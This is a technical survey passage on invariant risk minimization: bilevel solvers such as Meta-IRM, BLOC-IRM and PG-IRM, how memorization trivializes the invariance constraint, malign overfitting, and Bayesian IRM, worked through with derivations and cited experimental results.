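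Either the paper's simulated results or its description of the data must be wrong. The paper says that the stable feature predicts the label with 80% accuracy, and that the spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 0.1% of the time in the four test environments. Any accuracy a predictor gains from the spurious feature in one environment is cancelled by a loss in the opposite one, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 80%, but the paper reports averages of up to 89%.

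## Differentiating through each environment's classifier

Adversarial methods train a classifier in each environment to measure how far the shared classifier is from optimal. A bilevel solver instead calculates how each environment's best classifier would change with the representation, and accounts for that change when updating the representation. This is the standard gradient approach to two-level problems. Meta-IRM and BLOC-IRM, the two best-known attempts to apply it to IRM, replace the best classifier with the result of very few gradient steps.

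### How the best classifier moves

Let $w_e^*(\Phi)$ be the best classifier for environment $e$ on the representation $\Phi$. The gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier is zero there, and it must stay zero as $\Phi$ changes. Differentiating this condition gives the implicit-function formula, which Zhang and colleagues derive in their introduction to bilevel optimization:

$$\frac{d w_e^*}{d\Phi} = -\big[\nabla^2_{ww} R_e\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{w\Phi} R_e.$$

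The second factor measures how a change in the representation moves the gradient away from zero. The first factor, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), converts that shift into the change in the classifier that brings the gradient back to zero.

The formula matters only if the upper level evaluates a classifier on a risk that the classifier does not minimize. If each environment's risk were measured with that environment's own best classifier, changing the classifier slightly would not change the risk to first order, and the solver could omit the classifier's derivative. Meta-IRM needs the derivative because it tests each environment's classifier on the other environments, and BLOC-IRM needs it because it averages the classifiers.

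For the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$ from the running example, the average of the two best classifiers is $(0.65, 0.35/c)$. The derivative of the total risk with respect to $c$ has two parts. At $c = 1$, the part with the classifier held fixed is 0.315, which alone would favor shrinking $c$. The other part comes from the classifiers' weights on $cX_2$, which scale as $1/c$, and it contributes −0.315. The full derivative is zero because rescaling $X_2$ leaves the predictions unchanged once the classifiers adjust.

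Inverting the Hessian takes the most computation. A linear classifier on 390 features has a Hessian of about 152,000 entries, which is manageable, but the number of entries grows with the square of the classifier's size. For larger classifiers, solvers iteratively solve a linear system instead of forming the inverse. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that the amount of computation in this step does not depend on how the lower-level problem was solved, but that the step takes many products of the Hessian with a vector, and more of them when the problem is poorly conditioned. Of the shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues describe, the one needing the least computation replaces the Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix, which ignores the risk's actual curvature.

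### Unrolling a few steps

The alternative is to run $K$ steps of gradient descent on the classifier and differentiate through those steps. If the step size is $\beta$ and the starting point does not depend on $\Phi$, the derivative builds up as

$$\frac{dw_k}{d\Phi} = \big(I - \beta\nabla^2_{ww}R_e\big)\frac{dw_{k-1}}{d\Phi} - \beta\,\nabla^2_{w\Phi}R_e, \qquad \frac{dw_0}{d\Phi} = 0.$$

This needs no inverse. For $K = 1$ only the last term remains, so the derivative gives the direction in which the first step would change but not where the classifier would end up.

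Stopping early shrinks the derivative. If the risk is a parabola in the classifier with curvature $h$, then $K$ steps of size $\beta$ recover a fraction $1 - (1-\beta h)^K$ of the true derivative. With $h = 2$ and $\beta = 0.002$, one step recovers 0.4% of it, and recovering 90% takes about 575 steps. When the classifier has several coefficients, convergence is slowest in the direction where the risk curves least. For $(X_1, cX_2)$ in environment 1 with a step size of 0.5, covering 90% of the distance to the best classifier in that direction takes about 115 steps at $c = 0.1$ and 11,500 at $c = 0.01$. Unrolling is therefore least accurate near $c = 0$, where the invariant solution lies.

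Memory also limits unrolling. Forward differentiation must carry a matrix with an entry for every pair of classifier and representation parameters. Backward differentiation needs only vectors, but it must store all $K$ intermediate classifiers. The computed derivative also depends on the lower-level optimizer. Zhang and colleagues note that if this optimizer uses only the signs of the gradients, the unrolled derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though the best classifier still changes with the representation.

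### Several best classifiers

Both approaches assume that each environment has a single best classifier. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) uses the equation $x^2 + \theta^2 = 1$ to illustrate the problem with having more than one solution. For each $\theta$ strictly between −1 and 1, there are two solutions, $x = \pm\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. They move in opposite directions as $\theta$ changes, so the derivative of the solution is undefined until one of them is chosen. At $\theta = \pm 1$, the two solutions meet and the derivative is infinite.

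When the best classifiers form a continuous set, the Hessian is zero in directions along that set, so it has no inverse. According to *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026), the upper-level objective may also be discontinuous, even when the lower-level problem is convex, and may then have no stationary point.

The running example has such a jump. The averaged classifier has a total risk of 1.46 for every nonzero $c$ and 2 at $c = 0$, the invariant solution. The derivative is zero at every nonzero $c$, so a solver that relies on it has no slope to follow.

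In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) study problems with several lower-level optima, where the solver may pick whichever is best for the upper level. They prove that the objective is differentiable as long as this pick is unique, and that the formula above then holds with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse. If two optima tie for best, the objective can have infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval. Their algorithm samples many near-optimal lower-level solutions, keeps the one that is best for the upper level and differentiates there.

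This theory does not yet cover the case that IRM needs. It assumes that the set of optima is bounded and has the same dimension for every value of the upper-level variable, but in the running example the set is a single point for every nonzero $c$ and an infinite line at $c = 0$. The theory also requires a positive lower bound on the curvature away from the set of optima, but in the example that curvature shrinks like $4c^2$ as $c$ approaches 0. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that a common older condition allows unbounded sets but relies on a similar uniform bound.

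A cruder remedy is to change the lower-level problem so that it has only one solution. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) does this with a doubly regularized lower level. The simplest version for IRM would add a small ridge penalty, $\mu\|w\|^2$, to each environment's risk, which stops the classifier from growing without limit to compensate for a shrinking feature. Without the penalty, the weight that environment 1's predictor puts on $X_2$ stays at 0.5 as the feature shrinks. With $\mu = 0.01$, it falls from 0.34 at $c = 0.1$ to 0.01 at $c = 0.01$, and the jump disappears. But the scale of the representation now matters. A network could undo the ridge penalty by multiplying all its features by 100, so the representation needs a limit too.

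The value-function approach, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a third family of solvers, avoids differentiating through the classifier. It requires the classifier's loss to be no higher than the lowest attainable loss. For IRM, this means that every optimality gap must be zero, so the adversarial methods already belong to this family. They need only the lowest risk, whose derivative does not depend on how the classifier that attains it changes.

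### Meta-IRM

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, borrowed their solver from meta-learning, where a model learns parameters that adapt quickly to new tasks. In meta-IRM, the environments take the place of the tasks. Starting from the model's parameters $\theta$, the method takes a gradient step on environment $i$,

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta R_i(\theta),$$

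and measures the risk of the adapted model on the *other* environments. It does this for every environment and then updates the original parameters to lower

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} R_j(\theta_i') + \lambda\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the risks in the sum. The update differentiates through the inner step, so it involves second derivatives of the risk. The inner loop may also take more than one step, though Bae and colleagues found that fewer were enough once they added the penalty on the spread. At test time the model uses $\theta$ without adapting it.

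On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, meta-IRM reached 70.4 ± 0.9% accuracy in 2021, compared with 66.9 ± 2.5% for IRMv1 and 68.6 ± 1.2% for V-REx, a method that penalizes the variance of the environments' risks. Meta-IRM also scored 70.9% and 70.8% on data like the two training environments, so its accuracy hardly depended on the colours. With half as much training data, its accuracy on reversed colours fell to 68.3% and IRMv1's to 58.5%.

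Bae and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version of meta-IRM | Colours as in training (10% flipped) | Colours reversed (90% flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| No penalty on the spread | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| No second derivatives | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| Same environment in both loops | 89.3% | 13.6% |

Using different environments in the two loops matters most. Without this, the method behaves like ERM because it never tests what the model learned from one environment on data from another. Dropping the second derivatives lowers performance by 11 points and makes the results much more variable, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. This is the best evidence in the IRM literature that differentiating through the inner step helps.

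### Does meta-IRM solve the exact problem?

Bae and colleagues say their method solves IRM's two-level problem "without simplification". They match the inner step to the lower-level problem and the outer update to the choice of representation. There are several reasons to doubt their claim.

The inner step changes all the parameters, although the lower-level problem holds the representation fixed. To address this mismatch, Bae and colleagues compared each layer's output before and after the inner step. They found that the outputs of the first two layers barely changed, while the classifier's output changed more. So the step acts mostly on the classifier, at least in this small network shortly before convergence.

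A gradient step also isn't a minimum, and the difference affects what the method rewards. For a small $\alpha$,

$$R_j(\theta_i') \approx R_j(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla R_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla R_j(\theta).$$

The loss is low when the ordinary risk is low and the environments' gradients point the same way, so that a step that helps one environment also helps the other. This property is transfer, which differs from invariance. At the invariant coefficients (1, 0) of the running example, both environments have the gradient (0, −2). A descent step in either environment would therefore put more weight on the spurious feature, and the loss is lower because the two gradients align.

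The table shows the coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ that minimize the meta-IRM loss for a plain linear regression, with one inner step, known distributions and no penalty on the spread.

| Inner step size $\alpha$ | Coefficients | Average training risk | Risk when $X_2$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (ERM) | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.71 | 2.06 |
| 0.05 | (0.74, 0.20) | 0.74 | 1.70 |
| 0.08 | (0.68, 0.00) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
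| 0.10 | (0.52, −0.27) | 2.35 | 0.65 |

None of these is the invariant predictor. The step size determines whether the model relies on the spurious feature, ignores it or predicts against it. At $\alpha = 0.10$ the unadapted model does worse in training than always predicting 0, because the loss is computed only after the model takes a step. This is an extreme case, since a linear regression has no separate representation, but it also makes the exact problem easiest to state.

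Solving the inner problem perfectly would not be enough either. If the representation stays fixed and each environment finds its best classifier using both features, the two classifiers' risks in each other's environments are 1.25 and 0.68. Their total is 1.93, compared with 2.00 using $X_1$ alone, so the method would keep the spurious feature unless the weight on the spread exceeded about 0.25. The method therefore needs the spread penalty, as the ablation also suggests. But the penalty favors equal risks, and an invariant predictor has unequal risks whenever some environments have noisier labels than others. Small differences in label noise did no harm in practice. When Bae and colleagues varied the gap in label noise between the training environments from 0 to 5 percentage points, meta-IRM held up better than IRMv1.

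Bae and colleagues' most striking result is evidence against the claim, though they present it as a failure of IRMv1. They added a second shortcut to Colored MNIST, a small patch whose position also predicts the label. In one training environment the colour is wrong 10% of the time and the patch 20%, and in the other the rates are swapped. With both shortcuts reversed at test time, meta-IRM scored 54.5% and IRMv1 13.4%.

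But a model can count how many of the two shortcuts point to the label 1. If both do, the label is 1 in 97% of images. If they disagree, it is 1 in half of them. These figures are the same in both training environments, because swapping the error rates does not affect the count. Combined with the shape of the digit, the count gives an invariant predictor that also has the lowest total risk, so the exact problem selects it even though it uses the shortcuts. It should score 94.5% when both shortcuts are wrong 10% of the time, 88.0% at 20% and 14.5% at 90%. IRMv1 scored 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4%.

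So IRMv1 apparently found something very close to the exact solution, which fails when the shortcuts reverse. Meta-IRM avoided the shortcuts because it was optimizing something else, but it learned little in their place, since 54.5% accuracy is barely better than guessing.

### BLOC-IRM

Zhang and colleagues, in their study of IRM training, started from the averaging game of Ahuja and colleagues and objected that it produces an ensemble instead of one invariant classifier. Their method, BLOC-IRM, gives each environment an ordinary lower-level problem of its own and then averages the solutions:

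$$w_e^*(\Phi) \in \arg\min_{w} R_e(w\circ\Phi), \qquad \bar w(\Phi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e w_e^*(\Phi).$$

In the game, each environment's classifier is trained to improve the average classifier. Here, each one minimizes only its own environment's risk. This makes the problem much easier for a standard solver, because the lower-level problems are separate and unconstrained, and the average classifier can be differentiated by averaging the derivatives of the individual classifiers.

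But the averaged classifier need not be optimal in any environment. With both features of the running example, it is (0.65, 0.35), which is optimal in neither environment. If the upper level minimizes only the total risk, it still selects both features, because their total risk is 1.46, compared with 2 for $X_1$ alone. After the reversal, the averaged predictor has a risk of 2.43, which is worse than ERM's. Averaging forces the classifiers to agree whatever the features are, so their agreement no longer gives any information about the representation.

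Zhang and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments. When they trained the averaged version on Colored MNIST, the gradient of each environment's risk at the average stayed large. They therefore added a penalty on that gradient to the upper level, which gives the full BLOC-IRM objective:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(\bar w(\Phi)\circ\Phi) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_w R_e(\bar w(\Phi)\circ\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

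With the penalty, the gradients quickly fell towards zero. In the example, the penalty is $2.61\gamma$ for a representation that uses both features and zero for one that uses only $X_1$. If the representation could only keep or drop a feature, any $\gamma$ above 0.21 would remove $X_2$.

### What is left of the lower level

The same study introduced a simpler method, IRMv0, which applies this penalty without any lower-level problem. It treats the classifier as a free variable and trains it together with the representation:

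$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(w\circ\Phi) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_w R_e(w\circ\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

In practice BLOC-IRM is very close to this. Zhang and colleagues unrolled a single step in all their experiments, and their algorithm replaces every environment's classifier with the average after each round, so all the classifiers start the next round from the same point. With plain gradient descent, averaging them after one step each is the same as taking one step on the pooled data with a single shared classifier. On Colored MNIST, each classifier has its own Adam optimizer, so the match is only approximate.

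BLOC-IRM still differs from IRMv0 in two ways. Its classifier is trained only on the risk, with the penalty acting on the representation, whereas IRMv0's penalty also trains the classifier. BLOC-IRM also differentiates through the classifier's one gradient step. With the learning rate of 0.002 that Zhang and colleagues used on Colored MNIST, that derivative is tiny. For the averaged classifier at $c = 1$, one plain gradient step gives a correction of about −0.006, while the exact correction is −0.315. BLOC-IRM outscored IRMv0 by about a point on Colored MNIST, but without runs that use a larger $K$ or leave out the derivative, it is unclear which difference is responsible. Adding the same lower level to three other penalties, including IRMv1's, lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 5.7 points compared with using those penalties alone.

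Freeing the classifier also brings back the redundancy that IRMv1 removed. If the representation shrinks and a linear classifier grows to match, the predictions stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the classifier shrinks along with the features. On $(X_1, cX_2)$ the penalty of the averaged classifier is $2.61\gamma c^2$. Even with the $\gamma = 10^6$ that Zhang and colleagues used, any $c$ below about 0.00046 gives the spurious solution a lower objective than the invariant one. In general, for IRMv0 with a linear classifier and no bias term, scaling the ERM predictor's features towards zero and its classifier up to match brings the objective towards the ERM risk for every $\gamma$, so the true optimum of the penalized problem is ERM.

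Training doesn't reach a classifier that compensates for the shrinking features, because the coefficients would have to be in the hundreds or thousands and the classifier's gradients shrink along with the features. With one small step per round, the classifier adapts much more slowly than the representation, so a shrinking feature loses its influence on the predictions. BLOC-IRM thus benefits from solving its lower level badly, since an exact solver would increase the coefficients to compensate and leave the predictions unchanged. The falling gradients that Zhang and colleagues observed are consistent with an invariant representation, but shrinking features would also produce them.

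A free linear classifier doesn't make the test stricter than IRMv1's either. The representation can put its whole prediction into one feature and set the others to zero, so the classifier can only rescale that prediction. Every solution that satisfies IRMv1's gradient condition therefore satisfies IRMv0's, including the two-bit predictor of Kamath and colleagues that relies on colour more than ERM does. BLOC-IRM scored slightly above ERM on that problem, where IRMv1 scored well below it, but its objective does not rule out that predictor. With a nonlinear classifier, the test would be harder to satisfy in this way, but a zero gradient would no longer guarantee a minimum.

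### Projection and later solvers

A third solver, PG-IRM, trains one linear classifier per environment and uses a projection to move each gradually towards the others while the features train. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* to tell live faces from printed photographs and replayed videos across different cameras. For each environment's best classifier, let $D$ be the distance to the farthest of the other environments' sets of best classifiers. PG-IRM requires $D \le \alpha D$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

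Sun and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the exact problem for any such $\alpha$, since a distance can be no larger than a fraction of itself only if it is zero. With both features of the running example, the best classifiers are 0.42 apart, so they violate the constraint for every such $\alpha$. The theorem restates the IRM constraint, but training still has to satisfy it. During training, a projection can bring the classifiers together on any features, as averaging does, without making them optimal. The features in PG-IRM have a fixed total length, which stops the network from shrinking all of them at once, although it could still shrink one relative to the rest.

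PG-IRM remains in use. *DADM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to face detection with colour, depth and infrared cameras, repeating the equivalence claim and keeping the same solver.

More recent bilevel work on robustness uses an easier lower-level problem. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train the representation at the upper level, on held-out data, and a linear classifier at the lower level. A ridge penalty makes the best classifier unique, and a second penalty limits the representation's parameters. Their solver penalizes a gap between two value functions, which avoids inverting a Hessian or unrolling optimization steps. This approach relies on the groups sharing one lower-level problem, minimizing a weighted risk that emphasizes the groups with the highest losses, whereas in IRM each environment has its own problem.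 In the running example, if the penalties are negligible and the weight falls entirely on the worse environment, the shared problem's best classifier on both features is (0.8, 0.2), which is environment 2's own optimum and still uses the spurious feature.

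## How a perfect fit to the training data makes the constraint trivial

The methods described so far all test whether a different classifier would lower the loss in any environment. In practice they run this test on the training examples, and a large enough network can fit all of these, including the mislabeled ones. Such a network satisfies the IRM constraint whatever features it uses. A better solver does not help, because the network is already an exact solution.

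### Why zero loss solves the exact problem

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved this for any finite training set and any model with the capacity to reach zero loss on it. The proof needs only a loss that is never negative. Let $\hat R_e$ be the risk on the training examples of environment $e$, and suppose $\hat R_e(w \circ \Phi) = 0$ in every environment. For any other classifier $v$,

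$$\hat R_e(v \circ \Phi) \ \ge\ 0 \ =\ \hat R_e(w \circ \Phi),$$

so $w$ solves every lower-level problem. The total risk is also zero, which no predictor can improve on, so $w$ and $\Phi$ solve the exact problem. A predictor with any training loss at all is not a solution.

That rules out the predictor IRM is meant to find. With the label noise in Colored MNIST, the best predictor based on shape alone has an average cross-entropy of about 0.56, while a network that memorizes the training labels gets close to zero. No predictor could get that low on the true distributions, because nothing in an image shows whether its label is wrong.

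A network could memorize the images with or without their colour. Its loss would be zero either way, so the objective does not favour one solution over the other.

The IRMv1 penalty is zero whenever the training loss is zero, because a nonnegative differentiable function has zero gradient wherever it equals zero. Lin and colleagues prove the same for V-REx, since risks that are all zero have no variance, and for Invariant Rationalization, since no competing predictor can have a risk below zero. The argument also applies to the ensemble game, where no environment's loss can be lowered by changing its classifier. In meta-IRM, the inner gradient step leaves a zero-loss model unchanged, so its risk on the other environments is also zero.

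Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but a small loss has nearly the same effect as zero loss. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, each environment's squared gradient is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the classifier. The squared gradient can shrink much faster than this bound. If a network gives every correct training label log-odds of 5, its risk is 0.0067 and its squared gradient is 0.0011. At log-odds of 10, the squared gradient is about 0.0000002, so the penalty adds only 0.002 per environment to the objective even with a weight of $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

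### More features than examples

The same failure occurs in linear regression. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) use data built like the running example, but with several invariant and spurious features and a third group of pure noise features. They prove that if there are more features than training examples, keeping all the features gives zero loss and zero penalty. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, the model can reach zero loss and penalty without the invariant features.

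Suppose there are 2 invariant, 10 spurious and 200 random features, and 50 examples from each of two environments. Fitting the data with only the spurious and random features means solving 100 equations in 210 unknowns, which is possible unless the examples are linearly dependent. The table gives expected values when the label noise has variance 1.

| Features kept | Coefficients | Average training risk | Average optimality gap |
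|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Random | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious and random | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 212 | 0 | 0 |

The invariant features do worst on both the objective and the constraint. Their gap is positive only because of sampling noise. The 200 random features contain no information about the label, yet they satisfy the constraint exactly. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (Du and Banerjee, 2025) restates the result for the best set with more features than training examples, which always does at least as well as the invariant set.

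Zhou and colleagues point out that their result assumes nothing about how the environments differ. More varied environments therefore do not help unless they also bring enough examples to make an exact fit impossible. Their remedy is instead to limit how many features the model may keep.

### The penalty vanishes while the shortcut remains

Lin and colleagues looked for this failure in three-layer networks trained by ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images. They tracked the V-REx penalty without using it in training, and recorded the share of test images whose predicted label changed when the colour was swapped. Both measures rose as the networks learned to use colour. The share then fell somewhat as they learned shape and levelled off at 60–70%, but the penalty kept falling to zero as they memorized the training set. The result was similar with IRMv1's penalty, with 70–80% of predictions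 still depending on colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer images.

ERM does not minimize the penalty, so this experiment shows that the penalty can be zero when a network relies on a shortcut, not that training with the penalty is useless. Lin and colleagues also trained networks with the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and Invariant Rationalization. This reduced the networks' reliance on colour, but 20–40% of predictions still changed with the colour even though these penalties also fell to zero.

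Accuracy on reversed colours dropped sharply as the training set shrank. These are the 2022 results, in per cent, for networks with 390 units per hidden layer:

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | ERM without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 64.2 |

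The last column shows that 5,000 images are enough to learn shape fairly well, so a shortage of data about shape cannot explain most of IRMv1's decline.

Widening the network had a similar effect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with 20,000 images, IRMv1's accuracy fell from 62.4% with 160 hidden units per layer to 36.8% with 640, while a network trained without the shortcut improved from 67.3% to 71.6%. With 50,000 images, IRMv1's accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 60.2%. Both groups found the same trend, but the exact figures depend on the training details. At 20,000 images and 390 units, Zhou and colleagues report 47.3% for IRMv1, 11 points below Lin and colleagues' result.

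Ordinary regularization helped only a little. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), IRMv1 had 95.2% accuracy in training and 21.8% in testing. The best predictor that doesn't memorize follows colour and scores 85% in training, so this network must have memorized at least a tenth of its labels. The usual weight decay raised test accuracy to 35.6%, and stopping training early raised it to 41.9%. Ten times the usual weight decay gave 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

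IRMv1 can still outperform ERM with a large network. In the 2025 experiments of *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, a ResNet-18, a much larger image network, reached 64.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST with IRMv1 and 30.9% with ERM. IRMv1's penalty was again close to zero by the end of training. Accuracy rose to 68.1% with a modified penalty that squares each example's gradient before averaging, so that gradients of opposite sign cannot cancel, and also penalizes differences between environments.

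This improvement cannot come from ruling out memorization, because a network that fits every label has zero gradient on every example and so zero modified penalty. For the best predictor based on shape, the average squared gradient is about 0.23, since the noisy labels produce large individual gradients. An exact solver would therefore still return the memorizing network, which beats the shape-based predictor by an even wider margin than under IRMv1.

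### Partial memorization is enough

With the usual weight decay, IRMv1 reached only 86.4% training accuracy on 10,000 images, so the zero-loss theorem does not explain its failure there. But a network can satisfy the constraint by memorizing far less than the whole training set.

Suppose a network predicts the label from colour alone. It is right for 80% of images in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, and this difference exposes the shortcut. Now let the network memorize half of the images it gets wrong in environment 1, split equally between the two colours, and give each of them the output it would normally give to the other colour. The network still has only two outputs, and each is now right 90% of the time in both environments. The same classifier is optimal in both, so the exact constraint holds on the training set.

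The average cross-entropy of this predictor is about 0.33, well below the 0.56 of the best predictor based on shape, so it is a better solution to the exact problem. If the colours were reversed, its accuracy would be 10%. With 10,000 training images split equally between the environments, the network has to memorize only 500 of them, compared with 2,500 when there are 50,000. This may partly explain why IRMv1 holds up better on larger training sets.

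### Malign overfitting

Since some zero-loss models are invariant, a training method might still happen to select one. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in a simple linear setting no method can do so reliably. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input in environment $e$ is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{Gaussian noise}.$$

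The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, and $\mu_s$, perpendicular to it, is the spurious one. In each environment, $\theta_e$ lies between −1 and 1 and sets the strength and direction of the spurious signal. The two training environments have $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 \neq 1$, and the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. Wald and colleagues measure a classifier by its *robust error*, the highest error rate over all $\theta$ from −1 to 1.

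They call a classifier interpolating if it puts every training example on the correct side with some minimum margin. For any such margin, however small, they show there are signal strengths and a dimension for which any learned classifier that achieves the margin has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. On the same data, a method that does not interpolate can make the robust error arbitrarily small.

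To see why, write the classifier as a weighted sum of the training examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. In high dimensions the examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the margin on an example depends mostly on its own weight $\beta_i$. Fitting every example therefore requires nearly all the weights to be positive. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the total weights on the two environments, the signal in the classifier is

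$$(B_1 + B_2)\,\mu_c + (\theta_1 B_1 + \theta_2 B_2)\,\mu_s.$$

A classifier is invariant only if the second term is zero. With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, this means $B_1 = 0$, but fitting the first environment's examples makes $B_1$ positive.

For example, suppose the environments have 800 and 100 examples, all the weights are equal and $\mu_s$ is twice as long as $\mu_c$. The classifier then responds about 3.6 times as strongly to the spurious signal as to the invariant one. At $\theta = -0.28$ the two signals cancel and the classifier does no better than chance, and at lower values it does worse.

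Adding a component outside the span of the training examples does not help, because the data contain almost no information about the two signals there, and in high dimensions an arbitrary direction is nearly perpendicular to both signals.

An invariant interpolating classifier exists in this setting, since $\mu_c$ itself separates the training examples. But many other classifiers also separate them, and nothing in the data distinguishes the invariant one, so no optimizer could find it reliably from those data.

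Wald and colleagues show that IRMv1 favours classifiers with large margins, so the theorem matters for this method. They add weight decay to the IRMv1 objective and show that, on linearly separable data with a loss such as cross-entropy, the solutions approach the classifier with the largest possible margin as the weight decay shrinks to zero. In simulations, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods beat ERM in low dimensions, but their advantage shrank as the dimension grew and they began to fit all the data. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to ERM.

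This is a worst-case result, because Wald and colleagues choose the signal strengths to make the theorem hold. When the two environments have similar numbers of examples and the required margin is small, the theorem needs the spurious signal to be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that interpolation can remain harmless in linear regression when only the distribution of the inputs changes, provided the inputs do not vary much more than before in the minor directions. That result does not cover spurious features, because their relation to the label changes.

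### Testing for invariance in a second stage

Wald and colleagues' remedy is to learn features on one half of the data and impose invariance on the other. The first stage trains a separate linear classifier, $w_1$ or $w_2$, for each environment, and these classifiers may fit their training data perfectly. The second stage combines them as $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$ and fits only the two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$. It maximizes the average score in favour of the correct label, while requiring that examples with $y = 1$ receive the same average score in both environments.

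With enough data, this condition forces $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, which removes the spurious signal. For example, if $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = -0.5$, the weights $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$ cancel it. Two weights are too few to fit hundreds of new examples perfectly, so the constraint is informative again. But two classifiers can generally cancel only one spurious direction, so a problem with several would need more environments.

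Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of water birds and land birds, using a fairness penalty on the difference in the rate of missed water birds between the two kinds of background. In a single-stage classifier, the penalty worked until the model had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate, then had no effect. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the whole training set, so the benefit came from the small second stage, not from new data.

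*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues that once a network has memorized the exceptions to a shortcut, no loss remains to push it towards a better rule. The paper's method detects memorization from predictions on held-out examples and uses those predictions to shift the network's outputs during training, which encourages the network to learn patterns that hold across distributions.

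## Bayesian estimation of the classifiers

After proving that memorization makes the IRM constraint trivial, Lin and colleagues proposed Bayesian IRM as a remedy. It replaces each environment's single best classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. In their experiments, it lost far less accuracy than IRMv1 when data were scarce. The estimated uncertainty may not be the reason, though, because a simplified version of the method just adds noise of a fixed size to the classifier.

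### Prior and posterior

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each value, and rescales the product to give the *posterior* distribution. The posterior is wide when there are few examples and narrows around the best-fitting values as more are added.

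Suppose a representation outputs one feature with variance 1, and the label is an unknown slope times this feature plus noise of variance 1. The slope has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. If $n$ examples give a least-squares slope of $b$, the posterior is Gaussian with mean $nb/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. The table shows the posterior means and standard deviations for least-squares slopes of 0.9 and 0.5.

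| Posterior from | 10 examples per environment | 1,000 examples per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.82 ± 0.30 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Environment 2 | 0.45 ± 0.30 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| Both, pooled | 0.67 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.02 |

With 10 examples the two environments' posteriors overlap, and the slopes could easily be equal, but with 1,000 the posteriors are far apart. Comparing only the best single slopes would give the same difference of 0.4 in both cases.

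A posterior does not favour invariance by itself. Wang, Yuan and colleagues illustrate this in *A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2023) with two candidate models and 100,000 training examples per environment. The invariant model has a training error rate one percentage point higher, but the other model fails almost completely in the test environment. The posterior strongly favours the wrong model because the invariant one makes 1,000 more errors per 100,000 training examples. Reversing this preference takes more than 1,000 labelled test examples, and more training data would make the preference stronger. Bayesian IRM therefore needs an explicit penalty for differences between environments.

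### The objective and its algorithm

For a given representation $\Phi$, let $q_e$ be the posterior over classifiers from the data $D_e$ of environment $e$, and let $q$ be the posterior from the pooled data. Lin and colleagues choose the representation that maximizes

$$\sum_e \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)] - \lambda \big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q_e}[\ln p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)] \big\} \Big).$$

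The first term measures how well classifiers drawn from the pooled posterior fit each environment. The term in braces measures how much the fit improves when the classifiers are drawn from the environment's own posterior instead. If each posterior shrank to a single best classifier, this improvement would be the optimality gap that adversarial methods use.

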